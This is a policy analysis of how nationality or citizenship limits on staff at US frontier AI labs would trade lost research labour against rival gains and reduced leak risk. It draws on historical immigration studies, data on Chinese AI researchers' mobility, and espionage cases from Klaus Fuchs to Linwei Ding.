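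Fewer Americans are likely to enter the field in the next few years. Enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and by 10.4% in graduate programmes in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The drop limits how many Americans can replace foreign researchers in the 2030s more than in 2027, because someone who chose another subject at eighteen would not have been leading a research project at twenty. These students also might not have joined a frontier lab anyway.

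Doctoral students are closer to the people that labs hire, and their numbers have held up better. Total doctoral enrolment in science, engineering and health rose 1% in 2025 to a record 315,100, according to a National Science Foundation survey reported in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026). But that total includes students who started years ago. The number of temporary visa holders starting full-time doctorates that year fell by 3,841, or 16.2%, and most of those lost students would have graduated around 2030. American students may take some of the places, though it's unclear how many, since new full-time doctoral enrolment also fell overall.

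This evidence suggests that labs could replace ordinary engineering work fairly quickly but would struggle to replace experienced researchers if every lab lost them at once. None of it gives a replacement rate.

### What happened when countries lost scientists

Economists have studied several cases in which a government suddenly changed which scientists could work in a country. The American quota system of the 1920s is the closest to a nationality limit. Congress restricted immigration by country of origin in 1921 and much more tightly in 1924, mainly to keep out poor migrants from eastern and southern Europe. It exempted professors and students.

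In *Immigration and Innovation*, Moser, Parsa and San (2025) used biographical directories of more than 80,000 American scientists to compare arrivals before and after the quotas. Scientists born in eastern and southern Europe had arrived in similar numbers to those from northern and western Europe before the quotas, but fell behind afterwards. If the earlier ratio had lasted, another 1,164 eastern and southern European scientists would have been working in the United States by 1956. An estimated 670 of them would have come as students and 122 as professors, so most of the missing scientists were in groups the law exempted.

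That matters for counting the people a modern rule would exclude. Exempt people may stay away because they expect trouble at the border, their families can't follow, or the country has announced that it doesn't want people like them. In a 2019 survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, 69% of respondents living in the United States called visa and immigration problems a significant impediment to good AI research there. But only 17% of the people invited replied, and those with visa troubles had more reason to reply.

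To estimate the effect on invention, Moser and colleagues sorted the physical sciences into 646 research fields. Scientists in eastern and southern Europe had been publishing in 332 of them before 1924, so any damage from the quotas should have been greater in those fields than in the other 314. American scientists patented at similar rates in both groups before the quotas. Afterwards, they produced 29% fewer patents in the 332 fields than would be expected from the comparison with the other 314. The shortfall was 51% in fields where most of the pre-quota scientists had worked in eastern or southern Europe. The 29% estimate comes from the main regression and is the one to use, although the paper's concluding section mentions a loss of roughly two-thirds.

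A worldwide shortage of new ideas in the exposed fields is an unlikely explanation for the U.S. decline. Canada passed no such quotas in 1924, and Canadian scientists' patents in those fields did not fall significantly relative to other fields.

Moser and colleagues estimate that the missing immigrants would themselves have filed only 1,331 of the 21,674 missing patents, or about 6%. Americans in the exposed fields account for most of the rest. Those already working before 1924 patented about 10% less than colleagues in other fields, apparently because they had fewer people to learn from and collaborate with. If something similar holds at frontier labs, counting only the excluded researchers' own output would badly underestimate H.

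This result calls for caution because it implies that each missing physical scientist meant about two fewer patents directly and another 36 fewer through other people, which is a large effect for one person. Part of the gap may come from the method. The study compares fields with one another, and the number of scientists working in the exposed fields fell by 18%. If some of them moved to other fields and invented things there, the comparison treats the move as a loss, though the country lost much less. American scientists' patenting also kept growing in both groups, from about 165 patents a year to 847 in the exposed fields and from 188 to 1,784 in the others.

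H is hard to estimate over two years because the losses may take longer to appear. For American scientists as a whole, the first statistically clear drop came in 1930–32, at least six years after the 1924 law, and the effect was largest in 1948–50. The quotas stopped new arrivals, but about 95% of the eastern and southern European scientists already in the country stayed for life. A rule that only blocked new hires might also look almost harmless after two years, because existing staff could stay. AI research moves much faster than 1920s chemistry, so the damage could show sooner, but how much sooner is a guess.

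Some of the damage also faded. In 1936–38, scientists who had worked in the exposed fields before the quotas patented about 16% less than their counterparts. By 1948–50 the gap had fallen to about 8%, and after that it was no longer statistically significant. These scientists seem to have found new collaborators or new problems. Immigrants from the affected countries who had arrived before the quotas became more productive, which made up for a small part of the loss.

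Germany provides a test in the opposite direction, since American chemistry gained some of the scientists the Nazis had driven out. In Behavioral Scientist's *How Immigrants Drive Entrepreneurship and Innovation*, Moser recounted that historians had long credited these refugees with transforming American science, but nobody had estimated their effect on native inventors. With Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, she compared American patents in the émigré chemists' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Their 2014 paper, *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, found that American inventors' patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Because the refugees might have gone into fields that were already growing rapidly in America, the economists also looked at the fields of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed, wherever they ended up, and still found a substantial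 increase.

In this study, the gain came mainly from new researchers joining the émigrés' fields, and the Americans already in those fields did not become more productive. That is hard to reconcile with the quota study, where established Americans lost output. Both studies show immigrants affecting research well beyond their own patents, but they differ on how, so it would be unwise to use a precise spillover figure from either one in an estimate for AI. The émigrés also included unusually eminent chemists, and a country doesn't necessarily lose as much by excluding people as it gained when similar people arrived.

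For a lab that has to dismiss current staff, the best comparison is German science under the Nazis. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the effects of the Nazis' dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of research buildings. Neither had much to do with how good a department's research was, which makes it easier to separate cause from effect. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing average ones.

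This supports weighting a lab's best researchers heavily. It is weaker evidence that people matter more than equipment in AI, because a frontier researcher can test very little without computing power, whereas a German chemist in 1935 could do a lot with a modest laboratory. A dismissed AI researcher also leaves behind code, data and trained models that her colleagues can keep using.

### Converting lost labour into months

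Suppose a rule leaves a country's labs with less research labour for a period of T months. The loss of progress at home is then:

**H = T × [1 − (1 − s)^a]**

The share of research labour lost after replacement is s, and the exponent a measures how responsive progress is to labour. Research then runs at (1 − s)^a of its old pace, so in T months the labs make T × (1 − s)^a months of progress at the old pace. The research lost, H, is T − T × (1 − s)^a months.

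If a is 1, losing half the labour halves the pace of research. If a is 0, labour makes no difference and something else, such as computing power, sets the pace. For a frontier lab, a is probably somewhere in between. If half the researchers leave, the rest can use all the chips and will presumably drop the least promising experiments first, so output falls by less than half.

For example, over two years (T = 24) with a = 0.5, losing half the research labour slows progress to about 71% of its former pace, a loss of 7.0 months of progress. If the labs replace half of what they lost, s falls to 25% and H to 3.2 months. The 0.5 is a convenient middle value and, like the other values of a in this table of H in months over two years, is not a measurement.

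| Labour lost after replacement (s) | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

Two people who agree on how many researchers a rule would exclude can still produce estimates of H that differ by a factor of three or four, because they choose different values of a. Someone who thinks labs are short of chips will choose a lower value than someone who thinks they are short of good ideas.

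The formula treats s as constant, but replacing lost labour takes time. If the labs lose half their labour on the first day and need six months to replace half of that, they lose 1.8 months of progress in the first six months and 2.4 in the other eighteen. H is then 4.2 months instead of 3.2. Splitting the period and adding up the losses from each part works for any pattern of hiring.

The figures on foreign researchers give a rough range for H. Suppose a country-specific rule removed everyone with a Chinese degree and nobody replaced them. If they made up 15% of research labour, as they did of the GPT-5 contributors, H would be 1.9 months, keeping a at 0.5. If a rule removed the 70% of leading researchers who were foreign-born or foreign-educated, H would be 10.9 months on the same assumptions. Neither number is a forecast. A real rule would exempt US citizens and perhaps green-card holders,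 which would lower H, though losing a few of the best people or frightening away some who are exempt would raise it.

The estimate of s can also include spillovers. If the labs lose 15% of their labour and the remaining researchers become 10% less productive, as established American scientists did in the fields that the quotas hit, the labs keep the equivalent of about 76% of their former labour instead of 85%. H then rises from 1.9 months to about 3. The 10% comes from a very different kind of research, but the example shows that a modest effect on colleagues can change H more than a more careful headcount would.

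Limits on access need a further adjustment, because a researcher who loses one model or file can still do part of her job. The June order, for example, kept some of Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models for up to 18 days. If those employees did half of the company's research and were a quarter less productive without the models, then s is 12.5%, and with a at 0.5 the order set Anthropic back a little over one day. The order's effect on H would be much larger if it persuaded even a few good researchers to turn down jobs at American labs the following year.

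## Estimate what rival countries gain

One can estimate R, the progress a rival gains from the people a rule excludes, by finding out where each person works next and judging whether she would have worked there without the rule.

### Where excluded people go

An excluded researcher can take another job in the same country, move to an allied country or the rival, or leave the field. Some students will never come. The outcomes below are for the United States as the home country and China as the rival.

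| Outcome | What the United States loses | What China gains |
|---|---|---|
| Another job in the United States | Some or all of her frontier research | Nothing, or a little if she now publishes work that a lab would have kept secret |
| A job in an allied country | Most of her research, unless an American lab employs her there | Nothing, or a little in the same way |
| A job in China | All of her research | Her skill and whatever she knows |
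| Leaves the field | All of her research | Nothing |
| A student who never comes | Her future work, if she would have stayed | Her future work, if she would not have gone home anyway |

The next step is to convert the people who go to China into months, using the same method as for H:

**R = T × [(1 + g)^a − 1]**

Here g is the research labour China gains because of the rule, as a share of what it already has, and a measures how strongly Chinese progress responds to labour. Suppose a rule excludes 1,000 researchers and 150 of them go to China, including 30 who would have gone anyway. If China already has the equivalent of 5,000 such researchers, g is 2.4%. Over two years, with a at 0.5, R is 0.3 months. If all 1,000 went to China, R would be 2.2 months. If an American workforce of the same size lost 1,000 people and replaced none, it would lose 2.5 months.

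These numbers are invented, but they show why R is usually smaller than H. Every excluded researcher leaves the American labs, and only some of them join Chinese ones. The value of a may also be lower in China, where researchers have fewer chips for their experiments. But the formula counts a newcomer as one more ordinary researcher, so its estimate will be too low if she can lead a team that China could not otherwise have built, or if she brings secrets with her.

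### Chinese researchers who were already in America

The best evidence on who leaves comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment follow-up to an earlier study of NeurIPS 2019. The earlier study randomly selected 175 of the conference's 1,428 accepted papers and traced their 675 authors. Of these, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were studying or working at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where those 100 were in 2025.

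Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The stay rate is close to that of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States through 2018, nine in ten of whom stayed for at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*

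The 87 stayed through visa delays, the pandemic and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Hostility alone evidently did not drive most established researchers out. But none of them faced a rule that stopped them from doing their jobs, which would be a much stronger reason to leave.

With a sample of only 100, the true share who went to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, allowing for sampling error alone. Sheehan and Zhuang also sorted institutions by where they are headquartered, so a researcher at an American company's Beijing office would count as having stayed.

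For R, the ten who left for China are mainly a baseline. If 10% of these researchers go to China over six years, about 3% would go in any two-year period even without a new rule, and an estimate should subtract them. Ten of the thirteen leavers chose China, which gives a rough idea of the split between China and everywhere else. That split may not hold for people forced out of a lab, because someone who wanted to stay in America might try another American employer first, or move to Canada and hope to come back.

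The ten were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Yang had offers and openings in the United States when he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start his own company, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). No American rule forced him out, so his return is not an example of R, although opponents of nationality limits often cite him. His career does show how much one person can matter if a rule drives someone like him away.

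Newer graduates may be more willing to leave. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student at the University of Texas said that about 30% of the AI researchers around them were going back to China. That is one student's impression, but the article also described Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou recruiting returnees at NeurIPS booths. Ten years ago, such companies had far less frontier research to offer.

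### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), written with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to the V4 model of April 2026. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

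Eighty of the authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Most of them are now in China, and they are the most cited group in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each, though a few famous papers can raise such an average a lot. Experience abroad was also more common among the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten of whom had spent their whole careers in China.

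Among DeepSeek paper authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart take this as evidence that America has a problem keeping the researchers it trains. But the figure doesn't measure what share of Chinese researchers leave America, because the sample would almost certainly exclude a Chinese student who earned a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google. Sheehan and Zhuang's 10% is the better guide to departures because they started with people in the United States and tracked where they went.

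The DeepSeek data are much better evidence of how much a leading Chinese lab depends on American training. Most DeepSeek authors with known careers never left China. In the 2025 edition, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States. A rule barring foreign nationals from frontier labs would not have affected most of these people, because it would not cover a year at a university.

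### Students who never come

A strict rule for labs could also deter students who had hoped to work in one. These students add almost nothing to R over two years, since most would still be studying, but they could make up most of R over ten years.

Chinese graduates were already becoming less likely to go to America. Among researchers with first degrees from China, 37% were at Chinese institutions in the 2019 NeurIPS sample and 69% in Carnegie's 2025 sample, though the two samples are not strictly comparable. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the later study, described both a push from the United States and the pull of a "formidable" Chinese industry, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Because the trend has several causes, an estimate of R should include only the students whom the rule itself deters.

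Those who favour keeping students out can reasonably reply that some of the students would have taken an American education home to China, which loses that benefit if they never go. Let r be the share who would return, and suppose American training would make each of them m times as productive as training in China. For every student kept out, China gains one home-trained researcher and loses, on average, the equivalent of r × m such researchers. China therefore comes out ahead if r × m is less than 1.

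If 10% of the students return to China, keeping students out sets China back only if American training would have made them more than ten times as productive. At the Texas student's figure of 30%, training would have to make them more than three times as productive. Someone who mistook the 70.3% in the DeepSeek study for a general return rate would get a threshold of only about 1.4 times, and might well conclude that keeping students out weakens China. The calculation leaves out any secrets the students might learn, but most of the students are at universities that publish their work.

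Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, reports that Chinese enrolment at US universities peaked at about 372,000 in 2019. Simon argues that limits on Chinese students weaken the United States more than they harm China, because the United States has been so good at keeping the strongest ones. That seems right for AI if the share of Chinese students who return home is anywhere near 10%.

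Some of what the students would have learned may never reach either country. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) reports that Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects founders and elite researchers to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. Li is concerned about the "tacit layer", the skills people pick up by working alongside each other. When those skills stop moving between countries, American labs lose them too, and China does not necessarily gain what they lose.

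### China's recruitment of foreigners

Over the past two years, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants to attract foreign scientists as well as its own graduates, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China keeps more of the researchers it educates but still attracts few foreigners, while the United States continues to draw people from China, India and South Korea, according to IANS's summary of the reporting, *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026).

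An Indian or British researcher who loses her place at an American lab is unlikely to move to Beijing, so extending a rule from Chinese citizens to all foreigners would increase H but barely change R. Most of R comes from Chinese researchers, who would be going home and already speak the language. A China-only rule would therefore do less total harm than a general one, but a larger share of that harm would come from helping the rival.

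Experts quoted in the same reporting warned that the data may not yet reflect recent American visa limits and research cuts, because many of the researchers in the study decided where to live years ago. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes people ranging from a Nobel laureate to the creator of a plant-identification app, but such lists are weak evidence of a change without a count of everyone who stayed or moved the other way.

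### Does China need the people America excludes?

The typical excluded researcher seems to add little to China's labs. Critics of nationality limits warn that exclusion helps those labs, but others reply that China now trains so many researchers that a few hundred more would make little difference. g shrinks as China's own workforce grows, and more than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers had built them without a foreign institution.

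The first view is more convincing for a few exceptional people. A leading Chinese lab may depend on a few dozen such people, and researchers with experience abroad are overrepresented among DeepSeek's most consistent contributors. If a rule sent five researchers of that quality to one Chinese company, dividing five by the national workforce would miss most of the effect. Officials would struggle to prevent this by exempting famous researchers, since the most important person affected may not be famous yet, as with Yang Zhilin, who was a new graduate in 2019.

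A sensible estimate of R therefore has a small central value and a long upper tail. In the earlier example, the central value might be 0.3 months, with perhaps a 5% chance that the rule drives out someone who saves China three months, which adds 0.15 months to the average. The 5% is a guess, and someone who thinks individual leaders matter more would choose a higher number.

If China does not need these researchers, one argument against a ban no longer applies. That is not a reason to adopt a ban, because American labs would still lose the researchers' work.

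### Qian Xuesen

The best-known example of the upper tail is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who came to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised the American military during the Second World War and questioned captured German rocket engineers as it ended. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship. The next year the government accused him of having been a Communist and revoked his security clearance.

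Qian decided to leave for China. US officials detained him and kept him in the United States under surveillance for five years because they feared what he could tell the Chinese. They let him go in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China. He soon became the first director of China's missile research academy. In 1966 China fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead, and in 1970 it launched its first satellite. Dan Kimball, the US Navy's undersecretary when Qian lost his clearance, later called his treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

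The five-year delay makes the case more informative. By 1955 much of what Qian knew about specific American projects was out of date, but he could still choose research priorities, train engineers and run a large programme. A waiting period for departing AI researchers might protect secrets in the same way without much reducing the value of their skills.

Nobody can say how many years Qian saved China. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and advisers from the late 1950s until it withdrew the advisers in 1960, and the first ballistic missile China launched was a copy of a Soviet one. Other leading Chinese weapons scientists had returned from the West voluntarily. Deng Jiaxian, who earned a doctorate at Purdue University in 1950 and left for China that year, later led work on its nuclear weapons.

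China also had very few experienced rocket scientists in 1955, so one more could transform the field. It now has thousands of AI researchers. Qian's career shows that a government can create a serious rival by excluding one person, but people remember it because it was unusual, and multiplying his effect by the number of Chinese researchers at American labs would be a mistake.

### Jobs that move to other countries

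American companies can respond to immigration limits by moving the work abroad. Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, matched H-1B visa records with data on US multinationals' operations around the world. She used two sudden changes in companies' ability to hire. First, the annual limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 for the 2004 fiscal year, which hurt companies that relied heavily on these visas more than others. Then, in 2007 and 2008, the government received too many applications and held lotteries, so chance decided which companies got their workers.

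Companies that lost access to foreign workers hired more people at their foreign offices and opened new ones, particularly in China, India and Canada. The average multinational hired 0.4 employees abroad for every visa refusal, and the most international companies hired 0.9. Jobs that involved a lot of research and development moved the most.

If the same held for frontier labs, one that lost 100 foreign recruits to visa refusals would add 40 to 90 jobs overseas. Those jobs would reduce H, because the lab would still get the work. They might not go to the people refused visas, and they might not add to R, since a lab worried about its secrets would be more likely to expand in London or Toronto than in Beijing. Glennon studied a wide range of companies in the 2000s, and some of the jobs they added in China probably did help Chinese engineers learn.

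A "foreign person" rule about access would also cover foreign staff in a London office, so labs could not avoid it by employing people abroad. It could therefore hurt American labs more than a visa limit that affected the same number of people, and give the excluded researchers more reason to join a foreign competitor.

### When an ally gains the researcher

If that competitor is in Britain, the United States has still lost the researcher's work, but China has not gained it. An ally may also share its results, sell its products to Americans and apply similar export controls. She can also come back if the rule changes.

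China can still benefit indirectly. A new employer in Paris or Toronto might publish methods that an American lab would have kept secret, or release model weights that anyone can download. Chinese companies can recruit there as well. An estimate should give a move to an ally some weight in R, though much less than a move to China.

British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to continue the partnership afterwards. But in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from sharing most nuclear information with any foreign country, including Britain. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led its design, and Britain tested it in October 1952.

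Britain built the bomb despite the Act, because its scientists took home what they had learned. But the Act probably slowed Britain down. Even with veterans of Los Alamos, Britain needed almost six years, much of it spent building the reactors and plants to make plutonium, and it tested its bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. An AI researcher who leaves for a country short of computing power could face a similar delay.

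Some British ministers wanted a bomb of their own whatever Washington did, so the Act was not the only cause of the British programme. The British bomb did not help the Soviet Union catch up with the United States. The Americans lost several years of British help, and both allies spent money solving many of the same problems. Congress relaxed the law in the 1950s, and the two governments resumed close nuclear cooperation under a 1958 agreement. The United States could recover an ally's help by changing its own law, but it could not recover Qian's help that way.

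## Estimate the secrets protected

William Penney took home what he had learned at Los Alamos openly. Klaus Fuchs, who worked there in the same British team, secretly gave much of the same knowledge to the Soviet Union. People who favour nationality limits want to prevent leaks like his. S, the progress a rival doesn't make because fewer secrets get out, measures what they would gain:

**S = p × c × V**

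Here p is the chance of a damaging leak during the period without a limit, c is the share of that chance the limit removes, and V is the number of months the rival gains from the leak. Suppose there is a 40% chance over two years that China gets hold of a method worth five months, and a limit removes a quarter of that chance. S is then half a month. This is an average, since the limit has a one-in-ten chance of saving five months and otherwise makes no difference.

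It is easy to overestimate c because the same secret can leak in several ways. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a foreign employee passes on a method and, independently, a 50% chance that the rival gets it some other way. The chance of at least one leak is 60%. Excluding all foreign employees lowers it to 50%, so c is only one sixth. If the method is worth six months, S is 0.6 months. If the lab had already closed every other route, S would be 1.2 months. A nationality limit therefore protects more when a lab has already blocked other routes, such as hacking.

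V is at most roughly the length of the American lead. If China is eight months behind, a thief who took everything an American lab had would save China about eight months.

### The case for restricting insiders

A lab can encrypt its model weights and detect when someone copies them, but it can't protect the methods its researchers remember in these ways. An engineer may pass on a method without meaning to betray anyone, since people naturally use what they know in their next job.

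Governments can also pressure their own citizens in ways they can't pressure other people. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Reach* (2021), the advocacy group Freedom House described how the Chinese authorities threaten the relatives of Uyghurs and dissidents living abroad. Saudi Arabia has sentenced returning citizens to up to 30 years in prison for things they posted online or even said in private while abroad, according to Connecticut Public's *Saudi Arabia cracks down on dissidents living abroad* (2022). A government willing to do that to a critic could presumably do it to an engineer who refused to help. Governments may also have gentler forms of influence, such as scholarships. A lawsuit covered in Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) alleged that Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter employee accused of spying on users for the kingdom, had earlier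 received a Saudi state scholarship.

Punishment is a weak deterrent to someone who can leave the country. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him in 2015, and American prosecutors have never been able to try him. Shaun Maguire, a venture capitalist at Sequoia, argued in October 2026 that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft", according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). He and Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, want the industry to focus on hiring US citizens.

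The arithmetic can also favour limits. With a at 0.5, losing 5% of research labour sets a country back 0.6 months over two years. A limit that lowered the chance of a leak worth six months of progress by ten percentage points would save the same amount on average. One well-placed spy can do enough harm to outweigh the work of many ordinary researchers, and nobody knows in advance which employee is the spy.

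### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its networking cards and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. By early 2023 Ding was setting up an AI company in China and telling investors he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

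A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria wrote that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has meanwhile sanctioned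 his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions list includes five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

A rule against Chinese citizens would have stopped him if it had already covered Google's chip and data-centre work when he was hired. A "foreign person" rule would have stopped him only if he had no green card. By barring him, Google would have given up the work he did in the three years before he began stealing. It also had another chance to stop him, since the uploads went on for almost a year.

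China's gain is harder to estimate. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". If that is true, V was zero, though it might have risen later. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to learn how Google gets thousands of them to work together, although it would still have to manufacture the hardware.

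### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, but not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January.

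The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against Alfozan. On 30 September OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and concluded that it had been there for about two days. Alfozan was not authorised to use the room or attend meetings in it. Five days after the discovery, a security camera allegedly filmed him back in the room, looking behind the television. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reported that the company's counter-surveillance team had found the recorder during a sweep. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

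The two sides dispute whether the Saudi government was involved. In a detention memo described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, and that he replied he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. They also say that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and that after his arrest a Saudi military official booked and paid for his family's flight out of the country.

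Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail, partly because the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. In late November the judge released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports both sides' positions. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors say they are still investigating and that his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI in September, many of which include discussions of possible trade secrets.

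Alfozan's immigration status determines whether export law would have applied to him. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, Washington Post, 2026) reported that he got a green card before he joined OpenAI. If so, he was not a foreign person under that law, and OpenAI could have shown him controlled technology without a licence. A rule against Chinese citizens would not have applied to him either.

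Only a rule barring all non-citizens from working at the lab would have covered him. Limiting what they could see would have added little, because OpenAI already barred him from the meetings he allegedly recorded. He had lived in the United States for more than a decade. In April, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had called for a faster path to citizenship for foreign staff. None of these rules would apply to an employee who became a citizen that way.

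Even if prosecutors prove every allegation, the case may add very little to S. The lead here is America's lead over China, so recordings that went to Riyadh would shorten it only if someone there passed them on or used them to help a Chinese lab.

### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

The best-documented leak of a decisive technology is the Soviet Union's theft of the atomic bomb's design. One of its sources was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who fled the Nazis to Britain, became a British citizen in 1942 and reached Los Alamos in 1944. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and he confessed in 1950.

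Theodore Hall grew up in New York, and Los Alamos hired him as a physicist at eighteen. In October 1944, while on leave, he approached the Soviets himself and began giving them information about the same bomb. American codebreakers later identified him from intercepted Soviet cables. The government never charged him, at least partly because a trial would have revealed that it could read the cables, and the public did not learn what he had done until the 1990s.

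A ban on Soviet citizens would have kept out neither man. A rule admitting only US citizens would have kept out Fuchs but let in Hall, along with David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, two other Americans whom historians have identified as Soviet sources at Los Alamos. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and James Chadwick, the British physicist who discovered the neutron.

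In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy concluded that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months. Historians, including David Holloway in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), usually estimate one to two years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans, so on these estimates spying may have cut the American lead by about a quarter or a third.

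Those estimates are for all the spies together. Keeping out Fuchs alone would have made less difference, because Hall had already told the Soviets about the same design. It would still have made some difference, because Fuchs knew more than Hall, and Soviet intelligence chiefs, who worried that the Americans were feeding them false information, could check the two men's reports against each other. The Soviets also had to wait for plutonium, whatever designs they stole, because their first reactor to produce it in quantity didn't start until June 1948.

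### Which rules would have stopped them

Two less famous cases are useful comparisons. The Department of Justice reported that Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research firm near Los Angeles and pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The stolen technology included systems for detecting nuclear missile launches. The Jerusalem Post reported that an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data (*Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*).

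The comparison below shows whether each rule would have barred each of these six people from the job. The rival country is China for the first four and the Soviet Union for Fuchs and Hall.

| Person | Only the rival's citizens | "Foreign persons" | All non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Yes | Only without a green card | Yes |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan (not convicted) | No | Not if he held a green card | Yes |
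| Chenguang Gong | Depends on how it treats dual citizens | No | No |
| Israeli citizen in Arizona | No | Only without a green card | Yes |
| Klaus Fuchs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Theodore Hall | No | No | No |

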